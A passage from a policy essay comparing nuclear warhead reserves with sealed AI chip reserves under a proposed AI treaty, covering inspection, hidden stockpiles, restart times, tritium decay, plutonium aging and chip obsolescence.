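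Mutual destruction makes hidden chips more valuable. If A and B destroyed each other's declared data centers, A would have five chips left and B would have none until factories could replace the losses. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A estimates that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that states could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. That is reassuring while the open projects exist, but after mutual destruction the secret project would have little competition.

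### How well does the comparison with warheads hold?

Spares to cover technical faults matter much less for chips than for warheads, because an owner can usually replace a faulty chip with another model, with some expense and delay. One exception is a flaw in the monitoring equipment built into a particular type of chip. Under the MIRI draft, owners might have to switch off every chip of that type, and spares of another type could then keep permitted services running.

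The political reason for keeping a hedge applies almost unchanged to chips. A government that had destroyed its surplus would enter a new race with only the chips it was running when the treaty failed. But those chips are also insurance, and they earn money in the meantime. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a state that broke the agreement they propose could move quickly with chips it already had. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if states also dismantled the supply chain. They still chose to let chips run because they think inspectors can monitor them well enough.

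Chips could also return to use faster than most warheads. If they had stayed in their racks, an operator could probably restart them within days, about as fast as crews could arm bombers. Chips in a warehouse would take longer because they would need servers, network equipment, cooling and electricity.

The state would then have to train a model, and the time needed depends on how many chips it has. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach their draft's limit on training. At the same efficiency, 100,000 would take less than three hours, and could finish a training run 1,000 times larger in just under four months. A million could finish that larger run in 12 days. Large systems are less efficient in practice, so the real times would be longer. But a larger reserve would still speed up the whole project, whereas an extra warhead lets a state destroy one more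 target.

Idle chips are as easy to hide as warheads, since they are small and need no power, but running them in secret is much harder. A hundred thousand H100s would draw about 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 would be difficult to find. A secret stock would therefore be most useful after the treaty collapsed, when its owner no longer had to conceal the electricity supply. To prevent such a stock, inspectors would need to trace chip sales and search warehouses as well as watch data centers.

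Declared chips should be easier to inspect than declared warheads. Inspectors could check serial numbers, switch on a sample, and watch a machine shred it. The owner could erase sensitive data from the chips before the inspection, whereas a warhead's design is itself secret.

Inspectors would still have to measure computing power, not just count chips. Suppose a state has 800 old chips and 200 new ones, each four times as powerful as an old one. It could destroy 500 old chips, half its total, and lose only 31 percent of its computing power. The MIRI draft avoids this problem in its limits on groups of chips by measuring capacity in H100-equivalents.

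The largest difference between warheads and AI chips is in production. The United States could not quickly replace its warhead reserve, but factories make AI chips in huge numbers. Rhodium Group reports that Nvidia shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips in less than a year. At that rate, a reserve of 500,000 chips would equal less than two months of output. Sealing old chips would achieve little if factories could make new ones without limit, so the production cap in Article VI is at least as important as any rule on storage.

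The United States and China would also depend on a reserve to different degrees, as the United States and Russia do with warheads. China would probably need spare chips more, since American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. But the United States might want a reserve too, because it relies heavily on factories in Taiwan and a crisis with China could cut off that supply.

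### The cost of leaving chips idle

One reader suggested START and New START as models for Greenblatt's proposal, but another called the analogy a bad one. The critic argued that warheads beyond what deterrence requires do nothing for the economy unless their uranium becomes reactor fuel, while even very old chips can do useful civilian work, so destroying them loses that value. A third agreed that the difference was worth keeping in mind but thought that people unfamiliar with the treaties would still benefit from learning about them.

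The critic is right about the cost. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s were worth about $3 billion. In a sealed store they would earn nothing and would probably lose value as newer chips appeared. This gives companies a strong reason to oppose both storage and destruction. The treaties are still relevant, because how much a cut costs is a separate question from how easily it can be reversed.

Russia's sale of weapons uranium as reactor fuel paid for nuclear reductions and made them hard to reverse. Using chips for civilian work also brings in money, but the chips stay intact, connected and ready for other uses.

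Limited use therefore suits owners better than inspectors. The MIRI draft would let the technical body slow the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needed much faster connections than running a finished model did. An owner could reverse the slowdown by installing better network equipment.

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much, so letting them run seemed fairly safe. That judgment looks weaker now that a leading AI company says its models have begun to automate the development of their successors, according to the Center for American Progress. If running a model can itself produce better AI, inspectors will be able to clear fewer chips for use, and states will have to seal or destroy more.

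### What terms would a reserve need?

New START limits deployed warheads but not stored ones. An AI treaty could avoid this gap by capping the total computing power of each state's chips, whether sealed or running. A state that wanted a larger reserve would then have to run fewer chips.

Two states with equal reserves would also need equal restart times. If A kept its sealed chips in a working data center and B kept the same number in crates, A could be running its chips months before B had connected its first rack. Negotiators could require both sides to store the network equipment separately from the chips, much as a treaty could require reserve warheads to be stored without their tritium. They would also have to consider electricity, since a country with spare generating capacity could restart sooner.

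Withdrawal is harder to settle. Nuclear arms treaties have generally let a departing state keep its remaining weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their terms go further than the precedents they found and would be difficult to enforce. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A state that leaves an AI treaty because it fears a rival would be especially reluctant to give up its chips. The draft's withdrawal article also leaves open whether the United States or China, each with a veto on the governing council, could block decisions about its own departure.

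Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, including switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, and data centers in third countries that could confiscate them. These measures would not depend on the departing state's goodwill, but they would make its reserve worthless. A government cannot be sure of keeping its own chips if the treaty fails while also relying on the treaty to take chips away from any state that leaves.

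A temporary reserve is easier to defend. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring devices for chips to take two to five years to develop, and perhaps one or two more to fit to existing chips. States could seal the chips that inspectors cannot yet monitor and set a date by which owners must either bring them into monitored use or destroy them. The TPNW similarly lets a new member store its warheads until a deadline for destroying them.

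The case for a permanent reserve is weaker. A state that kept one would already have chips in monitored use and probably access to factories making more. The sealed chips would help most in the first months of a new race, before those factories could add much, which is also when a rival would have the most reason to fear them.

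## Do stored warheads and stored chips keep their value?

A reserve is useful only if it works when its owner needs it, which may be years after storage. A stored warhead needs fresh gas and other new parts every few years, although its plutonium should last for most of a century or longer. A stored chip probably needs much less care, but it loses value if factories keep making better ones.

### The parts that run down first

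Tritium, the gas that boosts a warhead's explosion, has a half-life of 12.3 years. After t years, the fraction left is 0.5^(t ÷ 12.3). An unrefilled warhead has 75 percent of its tritium after five years, 57 percent after ten and 32 percent after twenty. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a pit loses only about 0.01 percent of it in five years.

GAO's *Capabilities of DOE's Limited Life Component Program to Meet Operational Needs* (1997) lists four parts of a nuclear weapon that wear out before the rest and warns that, without replacements, the weapon would eventually stop working.

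| Part | Purpose | Life |
|---|---|---|
| Tritium reservoir | Holds the boosting gas | The gas decays by 5.5 percent a year, and technicians can refill the steel vessel only a limited number of times |
| Neutron generator | Helps trigger the nuclear reaction | Varies by type |
| Power source | Supplies electricity | Varies by type |
| Gas generator | Opens the parachute on some bombs | About 20 years |

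The high explosive and plastics age more slowly. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, current American weapons were originally designed to last 20 years, and all of them are now older than that. NNSA completed the first W88 warhead with new explosive in 2021, which was 32 years after the type entered service, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024).

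Governments do not disclose how much tritium a warhead can lose before it fails. In a 2020 commentary for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Robert Kelley writes that Britain's Trident warhead has a yield of about 100 kilotons, but that its first stage would produce only 0.3 kilotons without tritium. He calls that militarily insignificant. It is still far more than any conventional bomb produces, but it would be of little use against a missile silo.

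The United States removes the tritium from its inactive warheads, so their readiness depends on supplies kept elsewhere. In 1997 GAO found that the Department of Energy could service the active stockpile but could not make some of the stored warheads ready until it doubled its capacity to produce reservoirs and neutron generators. The department planned to finish the expansion in fiscal year 2000, at a cost of about $27 million.

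Tritium now looks plentiful enough that a shortage is unlikely to limit the American reserve soon. *Quenching the Nuclear Stockpile's Thirst for Tritium* (Beldio, 2026), written by a senior NNSA official, explains how the agency makes tritium by putting lithium rods in two civilian power reactors in Tennessee. The first harvest, in 2007, was 223 grams. By 2025 engineers expected about 3,400 grams from an 18-month cycle, or nearly 2,300 grams a year. An older estimate from IEER, an American energy and environment research group, is about 4 grams of tritium per warhead. On that basis, 3,700 warheads lose roughly 800 grams a year. The actual margin is probably smaller, since newer reservoirs may hold more gas.

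### How long does a pit last?

Plutonium damages itself as it decays. Each decaying atom ejects a helium nucleus and recoils, knocking thousands of its neighbors out of place. About 90 percent of them return within a fraction of a second, but the helium stays in the metal and forms tiny bubbles. Scientists worried that larger voids might suddenly open and make the pit swell, as happens in some other irradiated metals.

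The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories concluded that most plutonium pits would last at least 85 years, according to NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006). They studied metal from pits that were 15 to 44 years old, samples they had artificially aged to 65 years, and data from old underground nuclear tests. JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, reviewed the work. Its report, *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), found that most pit types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years and that there were clear remedies for the others.

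Each of these lifetimes ends when a weapon's margin, M, falls to the uncertainty in the scientists' estimates, U. The margin is how far the yield of the weapon's first stage exceeds the yield needed. The lifetime therefore doesn't predict when a pit will fail. If aging reduces the margin by a steady amount S each year and the uncertainty stays the same, the lifetime is (M − U) ÷ S, using the values for a new pit. For example, a pit that starts with a margin of 30 units and an uncertainty of 10, and loses 0.2 units of margin a year, would have a lifetime of 100 years. If better experiments cut the uncertainty to 6, the lifetime would become 120 years, even though the metal is the same.

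Livermore's chemists then sped up the aging of plutonium samples by mixing in 7.5 percent plutonium-238, which decays much faster, so that damage built up 16 times as quickly (Heller 2012, *Plutonium at 150 years*). They also kept the samples warmer to speed up the metal's self-repair. By 2012 the oldest samples had reached the equivalent of 150 years. The chemists found no sign of voids and expected the metal to expand by only 0.25 percent in a century. The metal became stronger but more brittle.

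Tests on small laboratory samples cannot show how a whole pit behaves in an implosion. Hemley and colleagues had already cautioned that the relevance of slow strength tests to a nuclear explosion was unclear. In a 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to Congress, JASON found no impending problem but said the laboratories had given aging research too little priority and that their computer codes might be unreliable for old pits. JASON urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible". NNSA later drew up a ten-year research plan, which GAO reported in 2024 would cost about $1 billion.

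JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), the latest assessment, covers the first half of that plan and concludes that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly". Researchers have observed some effects since 2010, but none that casts doubt on how the weapons would perform now. According to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026), NNSA released a summary in August but withheld the full report. The summary gives no new lifetime in years, so the figures from 2006 and 2007 are still the most useful public ones. JASON expects updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030.

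A pit made in 1978, when the W76 entered service, will be 85 years old in 2063. If its warhead were last filled with tritium in 2026, about an eighth of the gas would be left by then. A neglected reserve would therefore become unusable decades before the aging of its plutonium became a concern. Its owner could still restore it with new parts, so neglect alone does not amount to disarmament.

### Can a chip go out of date in a warehouse?

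A chip contains nothing that steadily decays like the tritium in a warhead. Heat and electric current cause much of the wear on a working processor, so one that is switched off should age more slowly. Damp, corrosion and static electricity can still damage the boards and connectors around the chip. There is little public evidence on how many AI chips would survive several years in storage.

The commentary on the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty puts the life cycle of an AI chip at "typically only a few years", and justifies looser rules for selling chips than for selling the machines that make them on that basis. But the figure probably reflects how soon owners want better chips as well as how soon chips break. If a treaty stopped the supply of better chips, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones much longer.

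Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing power a dollar buys rose by about 49 percent a year after inflation between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. This happened mainly because each generation of chips improved faster than its price rose.

### Five years in storage

Suppose a state seals 100,000 chips for five years. Let s be the fraction that survives each year, g the yearly growth in computing power per dollar, and a the yearly gain from better algorithms, which let the same chip do more. The table compares the reserve with newly bought chips of the same total cost, and with what the reserve could do on the day it was sealed. The calculations use s = 1 (every chip survives), Epoch AI's 49 percent for g, and a purely illustrative 50 percent for a.

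| Case | Value compared with the best chips on sale | Work it can do compared with the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Production continues | s⁵ ÷ (1 + g)⁵ = 14% | s⁵ = 100% |
| Production halts | s⁵ = 100% | s⁵ = 100% |
| Production halts, algorithms improve | s⁵ = 100% | s⁵ × (1 + a)⁵ = 759% |

The reserve becomes obsolete only in the first case. A rival that spent the same amount five years later would get 7.3 times the computing power, so the 100,000 old chips would be worth about 13,600 new ones, or between 8,000 and 21,500 over Epoch AI's full range. The old chips could still do as much as before. They would be of little use in a race against a rival with new chips, but they could still train a model that the treaty prohibited.

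When production halts, stored chips don't become outdated, because no newer chips are being made. The reserve may even become more important, because the chips in use wear out and nobody can replace them. Suppose 900,000 chips were running and 100,000 were sealed in reserve. If a tenth of the running chips failed each year, about 531,000 would be left after five years, and the sealed chips' share of the total would have risen from 10 percent to 16 percent.

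In the third case the reserve becomes more dangerous while it sits in storage. If the chips needed almost four months to train a model when they were sealed, after five years of these algorithmic gains they could train an equally capable one in about 15 days. The gain would be smaller if the new methods needed more memory or faster connections than the old chips have. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on algorithms as well as the scale of training, partly because capability at a given scale has been rising rapidly. If the restriction on research failed, a halt in production would turn into the third case.

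Storage failures would not change this pattern. If 2 percent of the chips failed each year, every figure in the table would fall by about a tenth.

A stored warhead mostly keeps its value when other countries build newer ones. A new Russian design does not make a 1978 American warhead any less destructive, although better missile defenses might make it less likely to reach its target.

### Could a reserve expire by agreement?

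Tritium decays at a known rate, so states could disarm at the pace of its decay. In 1989, after safety problems had closed the American reactors that made tritium, a workshop co-sponsored by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences considered whether the United States and the Soviet Union could stop production and reduce their arsenals as their tritium decayed. The academy published the results as *The Tritium Factor*. In *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, Kalinowski and Colschen (1995) proposed adding tritium to a ban on producing material for weapons.

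Kelley revived the idea as a tritium cut-off treaty. He argues that nuclear powers would accept it more readily than a ban on nuclear weapons, because it would start slowly and they could leave if it went badly. He estimates that three quarters of the weapons that use tritium would be gone after 25 years.

If tritium supplies were cut off, reserve warheads would run out first, since each state would move its remaining tritium to the warheads it wanted to keep deployed. If the United States began with just enough tritium for its 3,700 warheads, it could keep all 1,770 deployed ones supplied for about 13 years. Russia, beginning with just enough for its 4,400 warheads, could keep its 1,796 deployed ones supplied for about 16 years. These estimates assume every warhead uses the same amount. A state that began with twice as much tritium would gain another 12.3 years, so negotiators would need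 to know the size of each state's stock.

An agreement would have to limit the national supply of tritium. A ban on refilling reserve warheads would not be enough, because inactive ones are stored without tritium until they are needed. Limiting reservoirs and neutron generators could also slow reactivation, but the 1997 expansion plan suggests that a state could rebuild its capacity to make them in a few years for very little money.

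The main objection is that a state could cheat. Rahman (2026), in *Tritium's Challenge to Disarmament Irreversibility*, warns that a state could make tritium secretly in research reactors or accelerators. At the old figure of 4 grams a warhead, it would need only 22 grams a year to maintain 100 hidden warheads. Kelley replies that inspectors could sample the air for escaped gas, and that a secret tritium stockpile would keep shrinking. This decay would make a hidden stockpile less useful, but it would not help much against a state that was secretly making more tritium.

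A cut-off would also be fairly easy to reverse while the Tennessee reactors were running, because NNSA could put the lithium rods back and have new tritium after one 18-month cycle and some processing. It would not affect simple fission weapons that use no tritium, which Kelley thinks India and Pakistan may have.

Stored chips do not naturally expire in this way. Their owner needs to keep them dry, test a sample occasionally, and store working software, spare power supplies and network equipment with them. Withholding new software would deny the owner better algorithms, but the chips would still run the old programs. Withholding network equipment would only cause a delay. Chips that need regular electronic permission to run, as under Plan A, could expire by default if the owner could not break the lock despite years of access to the hardware.

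The simplest substitute for tritium decay would be to destroy some of the chips every year under inspection. Shredding 5.5 percent of the remaining chips a year would match tritium's decay rate and leave about 75,000 of the original 100,000 after five years. But if algorithms were improving by 50 percent a year, states would have to shred a third of the remaining chips every year to keep the reserve from becoming more capable.
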